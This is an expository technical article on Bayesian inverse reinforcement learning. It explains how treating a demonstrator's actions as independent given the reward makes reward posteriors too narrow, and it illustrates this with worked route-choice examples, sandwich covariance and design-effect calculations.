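# The independence assumption in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and overconfident reward posteriors

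## What does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assume about a series of actions?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. A program receives a record of the person's choices and a model of the surroundings in which they made them. It then searches for a reward function R, a numerical description of the person's aims under which the choices make sense. The methods are useful when nobody can write the aims down by hand. The largest real-world application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is a model of travellers' route preferences, which a team at Google Maps fitted to 110 million trips.

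Applications on that scale generally return one best guess at the reward. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning returns a probability distribution over rewards, because several quite different rewards often fit the same behaviour and a short record of actions is not enough to tell which is right. The spread of the distribution matters as well as its centre, because a robot that plans cautiously, or that asks its user for help only when uncertain, uses the spread to measure its uncertainty. The spread depends on how much each recorded action counts as evidence, which the standard model determines by assuming that, for any given reward, every action is an independent observation.

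### The decision problem

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, a model of someone acting step by step in an uncertain world. It has a set of states (the situations the person can be in), a set of actions, and transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The reward function assigns a number to each state, or in some versions to each pair of state and action. The observer usually knows everything except the reward function.

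A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the discounted sum of rewards that someone who follows it from there can expect. The highest value that any policy achieves in a state is V*, and from V* comes the quantity on which the rest depends, the optimal Q-value:

Q*(s, a; R) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′; R), summing over next states s′

The Q-value of an action a is the total reward the person can expect after taking a now and acting as well as possible from then on. A commuter who hates toll booths may still have a higher Q-value for the toll road, because it gets him home an hour earlier. Since Q-values include future rewards, they can be used to compare the actions available at a single decision.

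### From one action to a posterior

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the model that the field still uses. The model starts with a prior, P(R), which is what the observer believes about the reward before seeing any behaviour. The prior can be flat between two limits. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior centred on zero when most states probably carry little reward, and a prior that favours very high and very low rewards for tasks with a goal. The data are a demonstration, recorded as a sequence of state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ), where each pair gives a situation and what the person did in it.

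To connect the two, the observer needs a likelihood: the probability of the behaviour if a given reward were the true one. For a single pair Ramachandran and Amir chose a Boltzmann likelihood, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value. In the form now usual, it reads:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(α Q*(s, a′; R)), summing over the actions a′ available in s

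The number α, or alpha, is the rationality parameter. At zero the person chooses at random, and as alpha grows the person picks the best action ever more reliably. (Many papers write beta for it. Others divide the Q-values by a temperature, which is 1/alpha.)

In this formula, the log odds of one action over another equal alpha times the difference between their Q-values. Rawat and Rust point out that choices can therefore reveal the differences between Q-values but not their levels. Some rewards predict identical behaviour, and no amount of data from the same environment can distinguish them. The independence assumption instead affects how quickly the data should distinguish rewards that predict different behaviour.

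For a whole demonstration, the model multiplies the single-pair likelihoods together:

P(a₁, …, aₖ | s₁, …, sₖ, R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

The reason that Ramachandran and Amir gave for the product is that the person follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or with earlier events. Bayes' theorem then yields the posterior, the distribution over rewards after the demonstration:

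P(R | demonstration) = P(demonstration | R) P(R) / P(demonstration)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each state-action pair adds its own term to a reward's log-likelihood. A demonstration twice as long has twice as many terms, even if the second half contains no new information.

In the original paper, Ramachandran and Amir wrote the denominator as a constant and left it out of their sampling algorithm, although it changes with R. Later papers write it out as a sum over actions. The sum matters because adding 10 to every Q-value under one reward doesn't change the predicted choices, but without the sum it would raise that reward's score at every observation.

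Strictly, the actions are independent given both the reward and alpha, because an observer who did not know alpha would learn something about it from each action, and so something about the other actions. Ramachandran and Amir held alpha fixed for simplicity, but acknowledged in a footnote that the probability of the evidence should also be conditional on it. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that related work usually treats alpha as known.

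### Ten choices between two routes

A small example shows how quickly multiplying the likelihoods shifts the posterior. A commuter leaves home each morning by route A or route B. The observer considers two rewards, R1 and R2, equally likely beforehand. Route A's Q-value is higher by 1 under R1, and route B's is higher by 1 under R2. Alpha is 1.

If R1 is true, the chance of A on any morning is e/(e + 1), or 0.731, and the chance of B is 0.269. If R2 is true, these chances are reversed. Each observed A therefore multiplies the odds for R1 by 0.731/0.269, which equals e (about 2.718), and each observed B divides them by e. Since the prior odds are even, the odds for R1 after a A choices and b B choices are e^(a − b).

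| Choices observed | Odds for R1 over R2 | Posterior probability of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 A | 2.718 to 1 | 0.731 |
| 2 A | 7.4 to 1 | 0.881 |
| 5 A | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |
| 7 A and 3 B | 55 to 1 | 0.982 |
| 10 A | about 22,000 to 1 | 0.99995 |

Ten A choices in a row are slightly unusual even if R1 is true. Under R1, the commuter should take route B on two or three mornings out of ten on average, and the probability of ten A choices is only about 1 in 23. Under R2 it is about 2 in a million, and the ratio of the two probabilities is the 22,000 to 1. Bayes' theorem compares the rewards on the list with each other, so a record that fits both of them poorly can still produce near certainty about one.

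The order of the choices has no effect either. Seven A's followed by three B's give 55 to 1, and so do the same ten choices in any other order. Someone looking at the original sequence might suspect that each morning's choice depended on the one before, but the product has no term for that dependence. If the ten mornings of A were really one decision, made on the first day and repeated out of habit, they would support R1 no more strongly than a single choice does, which is 2.718 to 1.

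### What independence given the reward means

Conditional independence given the reward is the assumption that, once the reward and the states are known, one action says nothing about the error in another. For two actions:

P(a₂ | s₂, a₁, s₁, R) = P(a₂ | s₂, R)

Economists treat the "error" in the model as a shock, which is something the person knows but the observer cannot see, such as a mood or a rumour of roadworks. In the version that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always takes the action with the highest sum of Q-value and shock. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities have exactly the Boltzmann form (with Q-values that also allow for future shocks). Independence then means that tomorrow's shock may depend on tomorrow's state but not on today's shock. In this model, a commuter who avoids route A today because of a rumour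 is no more likely than anyone else to be influenced by it tomorrow. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and attribute it to computational convenience.

It is easy to read more into the assumption than is there. Ramachandran and Amir wrote each factor of their product as the probability of a state-action pair, which looks like a claim that the states are independent as well. They plainly are not, since a commuter who turns onto route A will next be somewhere on route A. Bajgar and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, spell out how a demonstration comes about: the person draws an action from the Boltzmann policy for the current state, the environment draws the next state from the transition probabilities, and so on. The full probability of a demonstration thus contains a transition term for every step:

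P(demonstration | R) = P(s₁) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × T(s₁, a₁, s₂) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The starting probability and the transition terms do not contain R, so they are the same under every reward and cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) goes through this step explicitly, assuming that the observer treats the transition probabilities as fixed. Dependence between states, however strong, therefore does not invalidate the product. A sound objection has to be about dependence between actions that remains after accounting for the reward and the state.

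Actions can still be related before the reward is known. In the two-route example, the chance of an A on the first morning is 0.5. After one A, R1 has a probability of 0.731, and the chance of a second A rises to 0.731 × 0.731 + 0.269 × 0.269, or 0.607. Without this link, an observer could learn nothing from a person's actions. But the model links actions only through the reward, so it counts similarities with any other cause, such as habit or a misread map, as evidence about what the person wants.

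Asking someone to demonstrate a task may itself make their actions depend on one another. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented at a conference in 2016) uses the ordinary product of action probabilities for a person who is simply doing a task. For a person who is showing someone else how to do it, the paper proposes a model in which the demonstrator chooses the whole path according to how well it would lead an observer to the right reward. The probability of a path then no longer splits into one factor per action.

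They tested this on a grid with three possible goals, where some paths reveal the goal sooner than others. Among 59 participants, those asked to show the goal to a partner took the more revealing path an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it. A standard learning algorithm did better with paths from participants who were showing the goal, so this kind of dependence can even help a learner find the right reward. But the algorithm returned point estimates, so the result doesn't show how certain a learner should be after watching such a path.

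### The assumption in current methods

The assumption was still in use in 2024, when Bajgar and colleagues introduced ValueWalk, an algorithm that samples from the posterior by searching over Q-values first and computing rewards from them. They explicitly assume that the expert's actions are independent conditional on the Q-values. With fixed transition probabilities, the reward determines the optimal Q-values, so this is equivalent to the 2007 assumption.

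In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (August 2026) repeat the independence assumption almost unchanged and pair it with what they call the "standard" Boltzmann model. Their method, QVIRL, fits an approximate posterior instead of sampling from the exact one, and is fast enough to learn from the raw screen images of Atari games. The same product of action probabilities is now used on far larger problems than the small artificial ones of 2007.

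Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use the 2007 likelihood directly on data pooled from several demonstrators with different rewards. In their main test, two simulated types of demonstrator each supply 10 demonstrations of 20 steps. When the program has sorted the demonstrations correctly, it scores a candidate reward for one type by multiplying 200 factors, one for each step. They set alpha to 5, which in the two-route example would make a single choice shift the odds by a factor of 148.

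The evidence that these posteriors have the right width comes from simulation. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir generated behaviour from a learning agent stopped before it found the best policy, and from a planner that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Such a planner makes the same mistake whenever it returns to the same state, so its errors are hardly independent. But they mainly measured how far the estimated reward and policy were from the true ones. They showed the shape of the posterior in scatter plots from a problem with 16 states.

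In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues checked whether reward posteriors had the right width, using 100 random grids with five demonstrations of five steps each. They counted how often the true reward of a state fell inside the interval that should contain it 90 percent of the time. The figure was 88.8 percent for ValueWalk, 90.1 percent for QVIRL and 52.1 percent for AVRIL, an earlier approximate method. The first two passed, but AVRIL's posterior was clearly overconfident, meaning its intervals contained the truth less often than they should, because of the approximations in its calculation. However, the simulated experts drew each choice independently from the Boltzmann policy, as the likelihood assumes, so the check tested the computation but not whether human errors are independent.

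## Does a fixed policy make actions independent given the reward?

A fixed policy makes actions independent only for an observer who knows the policy. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer does not know it and has to judge how probable the behaviour is from the reward alone. Ramachandran and Amir nevertheless treated independence given the reward as a direct consequence of the expert's stationary policy.

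### From the policy to the reward

Let π(a | s) be the probability that a person's policy gives to action a in state s. If the policy is stationary, this is the chance of a whenever the person is in s, whatever happened before. For an observer who knows the policy, the probability of a demonstration is therefore proportional to a product (leaving out the transition terms, which cancel in Bayes' theorem):

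P(demonstration | π) ∝ π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₖ | sₖ)

People who want the same thing can still follow different policies. Two commuters may both want to get home quickly, while one believes that the bridge is always jammed and the other has never noticed the turning for it. An observer who knows only the reward must average over the policies the person might have, weighting each by its probability under that reward:

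P(demonstration | R) ∝ Σ P(π | R) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(aₖ | sₖ), summing over policies π

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this formula, with an integral in place of the sum. The formula multiplies the action probabilities under each policy, then averages the products over policies. The 2007 likelihood gives each action one probability and multiplies these, without averaging over policies. Even if each probability is the correct average for its action, their product generally differs from the formula's result.

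The two-route commute shows that actions can be dependent given the reward even when every policy is stationary. Suppose that 73.1 percent of commuters with reward R1 take route A every morning, and the other 26.9 percent take route B every morning. Each commuter's policy is stationary, and the chance of seeing A on any one morning is 0.731, just as in the Boltzmann model with alpha equal to 1. But the chance of ten A's in a row is also 0.731, because a commuter who takes A once always takes it. Assuming independence and multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.731 to the tenth power, or 0.044. If the percentages are reversed under R2, ten A's favour R1 by 2.718 to 1, the same as one A, so the last nine mornings add no evidence about the reward.

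The 2007 definitions allow this reading. Ramachandran and Amir first defined a policy as a map that assigns one action to each state, and later allowed the expert's policy to be "possibly stochastic". Under the first definition, a person always takes the same action in a given state. Probabilities such as 0.731 can then only describe the observer's uncertainty about which map the person follows, and the observer learns nothing new from a second visit to the same state.

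### When the product is correct

If the reward fixes the policy exactly, the average has only one term and the product is correct. This is true of the Boltzmann model with a known alpha, because each reward gives one set of Q-values and each set of Q-values gives one policy. It was also true by construction in the random grids where Bajgar and colleagues checked the width of their posteriors, because every expert followed the Boltzmann policy with a rationality parameter of 2. The product therefore relies on a much stronger assumption than stationarity, namely that in any given state, everyone with the same reward chooses each action with the same probability.

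The same gap appears when an observer combines several demonstrations. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present an expert with different mazes and multiply the likelihoods of the trajectories. They justify this by saying that the trajectories, "i.e., expert policies", are conditionally independent given the reward and the transition probabilities. This is true for an exact Boltzmann expert, because the reward and transition probabilities determine its policy in each maze. But a human expert with a habit of turning left would do so across mazes, so the trajectories would still be dependent given the reward and the transition probabilities.

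The product can also be correct when people with the same reward differ. Suppose a person's tendencies are independent across states, and the demonstration never visits a state twice. The factors π(aₜ | sₜ) then vary independently, so the average of their product equals the product of their averages. An observer who watches a driver pass each junction only once can't tell whether the driver's errors were fixed in advance, separately for each junction, or are made afresh. If the averages follow the Boltzmann formula, the 2007 likelihood is exact for this driver.

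The equality fails when a person visits the same state twice. The probability of taking action a on both visits is the average of π(a | s)², which exceeds the square of the average by the variance of π(a | s) among people with that reward. For the commuters who never change route, the variance is 0.731 × 0.269, or 0.197. Adding this to the square of the average, 0.534, gives 0.731, the true probability of choosing A twice.

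A person's errors in different states are also probably related. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, point out that a person tends to act consistently across similar states as well as identical ones, and suggest consistent biases, muscle memory and limited mental resources as causes. Mistaken beliefs also make errors related. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the policy depends on both the reward and the expert's own model of how the environment works, and the action probabilities multiply only when both are given. An observer who knows the reward but not the beliefs must average over the beliefs, which makes the actions dependent. For example, one wrong belief about the bridge affects the person's choices at every junction that leads to it.

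### Exchangeable choices

A stationary policy guarantees that repeated choices in the same state are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a sequence depends on how often each outcome occurs and not on the order. For example, if someone draws a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it ten times, every order of seven heads and three tails has the same probability. Yet nine heads make a tenth more likely, because they are evidence about the coin's bias. The tosses are independent for someone who already knows that bias.

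De Finetti's theorem generalizes this connection. *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem* (2018) describes an infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones as a "mixture" of independent sequences. In the commuting example, each independent sequence corresponds to a possible tendency to take route A, and the observer's distribution over those tendencies given the reward gives the mixture's weights. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but the converse is false. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the example of normally distributed quantities that all have the same positive correlation with one another. Reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but each one helps to predict the rest.

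*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) explains that de Finetti meant exchangeability to describe what an observer knows, not a physical property of the sequence. Independence here also depends on what the observer knows. A stranger who knows only that the commuter wants to get home quickly can learn a good deal about tomorrow's choice from today's, while a colleague who has shared the commuter's car for years learns nothing about it.

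### An unknown rationality parameter

Even within the Boltzmann model, actions are not independent given the reward if the observer doesn't know alpha. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treated alpha as unknown and, in their experiments, gave it an exponential prior with a mean of 1. In their model, the reward and alpha together determine a unique policy, and the observer averages over alpha.

With that prior, the probability under R1 that the commuter in the two-route example chooses A on the first morning is 0.693, and the probability of A on both of the first two mornings is exactly 0.5. The probability of a second A after a first is therefore 0.5/0.693, or 0.721, and after nine A's the probability of a tenth is 0.89. The observer already knows the reward in this calculation, so the probability rises because each A raises the estimate of how reliably the commuter picks the better route.

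The table compares three populations of commuters, in which single choices carry similar weight but ten choices do not.

| Commuters with the same reward | Probability of ten A's under R1 | Probability under R2 | Odds for R1 after one A | Odds after ten A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the Boltzmann policy with alpha 1 | 0.044 | 0.000002 | 2.7 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
| Each has their own alpha, with a mean of 1 | 0.11 | 0.00015 | 2.3 to 1 | 720 to 1 |
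| Each takes the same route every morning | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

Averaging over alpha lowers the odds considerably and accounts for differences in how often people err, but it cannot represent a person who habitually chooses the worse route. Alpha is never negative, so the better of two routes always has a probability of at least one half. Ten choices of the worse route therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, whatever prior the observer puts on alpha.

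Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also criticized the 2007 likelihood more broadly, calling it "ad hoc" and probably the weakest point of the method. In a second 2011 paper, *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found the Boltzmann form itself "hard to justify" and offered as an alternative a prior on how close to optimal the policy is. In the first paper's experiments, policies from their sampler lost less value than policies from the 2007 method. This is weak evidence for averaging over alpha, because the two methods also used different priors on the reward, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blamed the 2007 prior for the poor result.

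### An expert trained by reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir gave the example of an agent that has learned its policy by reinforcement learning as an expert who would meet their assumptions. Such an agent's policy is stationary, but its errors are not independent.

Their experiments used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value it currently expects from the next state. If training stops early, some of the estimates are still wrong. Suppose that in one state the true Q-values are 5 for going left and 4 for going right, but the agent has seldom tried going left and its estimates are 3 and 4. If it now acts on the frozen table, this one error makes it go right on every visit. With alpha at 1, the 2007 likelihood gives each of those choices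 a probability of 0.269 under the true reward. After ten visits, the choices in this state alone give the true reward a likelihood of about 2 in a million.

The mistakes are also not independent across states. Each state's estimate depends partly on the estimate for the next state, so an undervalued state makes every path that leads to it look worse. One wrong estimate could therefore cause several errors in a demonstration, even if the demonstration never visits the same state twice.

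The 2007 experiments used agents of this kind, so they were a harder test than one using Boltzmann experts. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and drew the rewards independently from a Gaussian distribution. They compared their method with Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, which returns a single reward. For both the partly trained learner and the short-sighted planner, the Bayesian method estimated the rewards more accurately and its policies lost less value.

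So dependent errors did not stop the method from beating the best-known alternative of its time. But both measures depend on the centre of the posterior and hardly at all on its width. Ramachandran and Amir estimated the reward by the posterior mean and proved that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest expected loss. A posterior with the same mean and a tenth of the spread would therefore have produced the same scores.

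The scatter plots for a 16-state problem come closer to testing the posterior's width. For two arbitrarily chosen states, they show posterior samples next to the rewards that had led the expert to produce the same trajectory. This is the right comparison because those rewards reflect the expert's real errors, including any dependence between them. Ramachandran and Amir judged the two plots to be very close, but they compared only two states and one trajectory. By eye, it would be hard to tell if a 90 percent interval contained the true reward only 75 percent of the time. They also didn't report the trajectory's length, and the product of action likelihoods might be nearly right for a short trajectory that seldom returns to a state.

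### Whole trajectories as the unit of choice

Another popular model seems at first to avoid the problem. The maximum-entropy model assigns a probability to the whole trajectory at once. Apart from the chances of the transitions, the probability rises exponentially with the total reward collected along the way:

P(trajectory | R) ∝ exp(α × total discounted reward)

Since the person appears to make one noisy choice of a complete path, one might expect the actions within it to hang together. Laidlaw and Dragan show that they do not. The total reward is a sum over steps, and the exponential of a sum is a product with one factor for each step. To predict the next action, the observer compares the weights of all the trajectories that continue from the current point. They share the same opening steps, so the factors for those steps cancel, and the result depends on the current state alone:

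P(aₜ | s₁, a₁, …, sₜ, R) = π_MaxEnt(aₜ | sₜ)

The reward and alpha together determine a single policy, π_MaxEnt. As in the Boltzmann model, the reward therefore fixes the policy exactly.

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the consequence with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. With a known reward, the maximum-entropy model still predicts route B for the fifth day, with the same high confidence as before. Their own model, which distributes probability over policies, predicts route A. When the reward is unknown, the maximum-entropy model can account for the four days only by changing its estimate of the reward, so the observer becomes increasingly confident that the person likes something about route A.

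### Demonstrators who are still learning

Stationarity can also fail because people who demonstrate an unfamiliar task often get better at it as they go, so their later actions follow a different policy from their earlier ones. The order of the actions then matters, so the sequence is not even exchangeable. A commuter who takes route A seven times and then route B three times may have discovered on the seventh morning that B is faster. Multiplying the ten likelihoods as if the policy were fixed still gives odds of 55 to 1 that the commuter prefers A.

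Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated demonstrators who update their Q-value estimates after each trajectory. Their observer runs a copy of the learner for every candidate reward. It scores each trajectory under the copy's current policy, then updates the copy using the rewards the learner would have received if the candidate were true. The likelihood is still a product, but each factor depends on what the learner has experienced so far.

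They expected learning to make inference harder and found that it can help. In their simplest example, action A usually yields an apple and action B usually yields a banana, but with probability ε the fruit is switched. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. If ε is 0.5, the action has no influence on the fruit, so an expert has no reason to favour either action and reveals nothing about their preference. A beginner doesn't know that the choice makes no difference. After receiving an apple, a beginner who prefers apples tends to repeat the action, and one who prefers bananas tends to switch. This behaviour reveals the preference equally well for every value of ε.

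Giles and Chan then constructed four rewards that lead to identical Boltzmann behaviour in the same environment, so no number of stationary demonstrations could distinguish them. When the demonstrator was still learning and had a rationality parameter of 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approached 1 over 500 trajectories. On a five-by-five grid, the learner could be more informative than the stationary expert when the rationality parameter was 2, but the stationary expert was more informative when it was 10.

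These gains depend on the observer knowing that the demonstrator is learning. The grid had 25 possible rewards, so each started with a probability of 4 percent. When the observer wrongly assumed a stationary policy, the true reward's probability was still barely above 4 percent after 181 trajectories. The observer did about as badly when it wrongly assumed a learner. A flat posterior would also give the true reward 4 percent, so this figure alone can't show whether the observer was uncertain or confidently wrong. Confident error is more likely, though, because the posterior multiplies so many likelihoods.

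Errors in the details of the learning rule did less harm. With one setting of the demonstrator's rule, the true reward kept a probability of at least 20 percent under most of the settings the observer might have assumed. This is encouraging for modeling learners, but all the demonstrators were simulated and used rules from the same family. Other methods for inferring a learner's reward require similar knowledge of the learner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) infers the reward from a sequence of the learner's policy parameters, which nobody can observe in a person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the trajectories, but assumes that the learner improves by a particular gradient method at a known rate.

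The observer that wrongly assumed a stationary policy did worst on the earliest trajectories and improved as the learner's policy settled. Giles and Chan take this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording. Rehearsal should make a person's policy more nearly stationary, but it does not ensure that two people with the same reward settle on the same policy. Any mistakes that remain after practice will probably recur throughout the recording.

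## How much faster does the posterior narrow than it should?

When a mistake recurs throughout a recording, the posterior narrows as much as it would after the same number of unrelated choices. The size of the resulting error depends on how many actions share a cause and how strongly that cause correlates their errors. Even a weak correlation matters. If 1,000 actions fall into 20 groups of 50, and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the actions carry about as much information as 170 independent ones, but the posterior is as narrow as if all 1,000 were independent.

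### One term for every action

Each action adds a term to a reward's log-likelihood, so it shifts the log odds between two rewards. In the two-route example, each A adds 1 to the log odds and each B subtracts 1. If R1 is true and the commuter chooses independently each morning, the log odds rise by an average of 0.731 − 0.269, or 0.462, per morning. The log odds grow in proportion to the number of mornings, so the odds grow exponentially.

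Now suppose the commuter picks a route on Monday and keeps to it until Friday, choosing A in 73.1 percent of weeks. The chance of A on any given morning is the same as before, so the product likelihood still adds 0.462 to the log odds per morning on average. But the commuter makes only one decision a week, and an observer who knew this would add an average of 0.462 per week. After ten weeks, the average log odds are 23.1 (about 11 billion to 1) with the product likelihood and 4.6 (about 100 to 1) with the correct one.

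Exaggerated odds are harmful mainly because they sometimes favour the wrong reward. About one in 35 of these commuters takes route B in at least six of the ten weeks, and the product then favours R2, the wrong reward, by at least 22,000 to 1. With a correct likelihood, odds that strong for the wrong reward arise in at most one record in 22,000.

Shalizi (2009) proved in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* that the odds between two hypotheses can grow exponentially even when the observations are dependent and the model is wrong. Each hypothesis has a divergence rate, which is the average amount per observation by which its log-likelihood falls short of the log-likelihood under the true process. In the long run, the odds grow at a rate equal to the difference between the two hypotheses' divergence rates, and the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses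 with the lowest divergence rate. The proof requires conditions on the prior and requires the averages to converge to fixed values, which they do for many dependent processes. Shalizi's running example is a sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are Markov chains with finite memory, none of which can reproduce such a sequence exactly.

### Score, curvature and the sandwich

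When the observer considers a continuous range of rewards, the posterior distribution narrows as the observer becomes more certain. Let θ be the amount by which route A's Q-value exceeds route B's. With alpha at 1, the probability of A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The true value of θ is 1, so p is again 0.731.

The score of an action is the slope of its log-likelihood with respect to θ, which is 1 − p for a choice of A and −p for a choice of B. At the true value, each A scores 0.269 and raises the estimate, while each B scores −0.731 and lowers it. The average score is zero because A is chosen with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269.

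The curvature of the log-likelihood is the negative of its second derivative, and it measures how sharply the log-likelihood bends downwards around its peak. In this model, each choice has a curvature of p(1 − p), or 0.197, whichever route the commuter takes. Curvatures add up across choices, so the total after n mornings is 0.197n. The posterior is then roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√(0.197n), which is 0.071 after 1,000 mornings.

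Most rewards have several parameters, such as one weight for tolls and another for distance. The score is then a list with one slope per parameter:

score of (s, a) = α [∇Q*(s, a; R) − Σ P(a′ | s, R) ∇Q*(s, a′; R)], summing over the available actions a′

Here ∇ is the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters. The slope of a Q-value with respect to the toll weight is the discounted amount of toll driving the person can expect after the action. So the score for this weight is positive when the chosen action leads to more toll driving than the probability-weighted average over the available actions. The curvature is again a sum over actions, but it is now a matrix, H, with a row and a column for each parameter.

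The posterior's width depends on H, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how much the scores vary. Close to the truth, the error in the estimate is approximately H⁻¹ times the total score. If J is the covariance matrix of the total score, the covariance matrix of the estimate is therefore:

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹

Statisticians call this the sandwich covariance, because J lies between two copies of H⁻¹. The variance of a sum includes a term for every pair of its members, so J has two parts. Writing uᵢ for the score of action i:

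J = Σ Var(uᵢ) + Σ Cov(uᵢ, uⱼ), with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

If the model gives each action the right probability, the first part equals H on average. If the actions are also independent, the second part is zero and the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹, the posterior's covariance. Dependence between actions changes only the second part. The product of likelihoods does not account for this change because H has no terms for pairs of actions.

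### The Bernstein–von Mises theorem for a wrong model

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem is the usual reason for trusting a Bayesian interval. If the model is correct, the likelihood is smooth and the sample is large, the posterior is approximately normal, centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate with covariance H⁻¹. The estimate varies around the truth with the same covariance, so a 95 percent interval contains the truth in about 95 percent of samples.

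Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior is still approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹ when the model is wrong. It concentrates around the best-fitting parameter, which has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process (the average shortfall in log-likelihood). But the estimate varies around that parameter with the sandwich covariance. The posterior's width therefore depends only on the curvature, regardless of the covariances between scores.

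A model can be right about everything except the noise and still give an interval of the wrong width. Suppose an observer fits a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a variance of 1 to n observations whose variance is really σ². The 95 percent interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the estimate, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. If σ is 3, the interval contains the true mean only 49 percent of the time, and this figure approaches zero as σ grows. If σ is below 1, the interval is too wide. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, stress that the problem remains even when the best-fitting parameter is exactly the quantity of interest.

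Kleijn and van der Vaart stated their main theorem broadly enough for dependent data, but gave detailed conditions only for independent observations. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (Koers, Szabó and van der Vaart, 2023) gives conditions that also suit dependent observations. As long as these conditions hold, the true process can differ from the assumed one in any way, so its theorem covers a product likelihood applied to dependent actions.

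Reward inference can violate the conditions in other ways. The curvature matrix must be invertible, and it is not when different rewards predict identical behaviour. In the directions of reward space that leave predicted behaviour unchanged, the posterior stays as wide as the prior however much data the observer collects. The log-likelihood must also be smooth near the best-fitting reward, but optimal Q-values can have a corner at any reward where the optimal policy changes. Finally, the data must outweigh the prior, which a few short demonstrations may not do. The theory is therefore a guide to how the posterior behaves when the record is long, in the directions that the data can identify.

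Approximating the posterior can narrow it further. Variational methods often use a mean-field approximation, which treats the parameters as independent of one another in the posterior. *Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) notes that this approximation systematically understates the posterior variance. If an observer treats dependent actions as independent, the posterior is already too narrow even before the approximation.

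### The design effect

Suppose that the actions fall into groups of m, that errors in different groups are independent, and that any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. For a single reward parameter, let each score have variance v. The total score of a group then has m variance terms and m(m − 1) covariance terms, each of size ρv:

variance of a group's total score = mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

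The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the ratio of the estimate's real variance to the posterior variance. Dividing the number of actions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent actions that would carry as much information.

The number of covariance terms grows with the square of the group size, so MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that tiny correlations can cause large errors when groups are large. They describe a simple source of such correlations, in which each error is the sum of a shock shared by the whole group and a private one. The correlation is 0.1 when the shared shock has only a ninth of the variance of the private shocks. In a more realistic version, the shared shock affects some observations more than others, as tiredness might affect a driver more at difficult junctions. If the scores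 have equal variances, the design effect then depends on the average correlation over all pairs in the group.

The 1,000 actions could come from 20 commuters with the same reward, each observed on 50 mornings. The average probability of choosing route A is p = 0.731, as the Boltzmann model predicts, but each commuter's own probability differs from this average. The correlation between two choices by the same commuter is the variance of these individual probabilities divided by p(1 − p), where p(1 − p) = 0.197. The correlation is 0.1 if the individual probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.14. This is a modest spread, with roughly two-thirds of commuters choosing A between 59 and 87 percent of the time.

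In units of v, the 50 variance terms for each commuter add up to 50 and the 2,450 covariance terms add up to 245. The total is 295, compared with 50 under independence, so the design effect is 295/50, or 5.9. The effective sample size is 1,000/5.9, or about 170.

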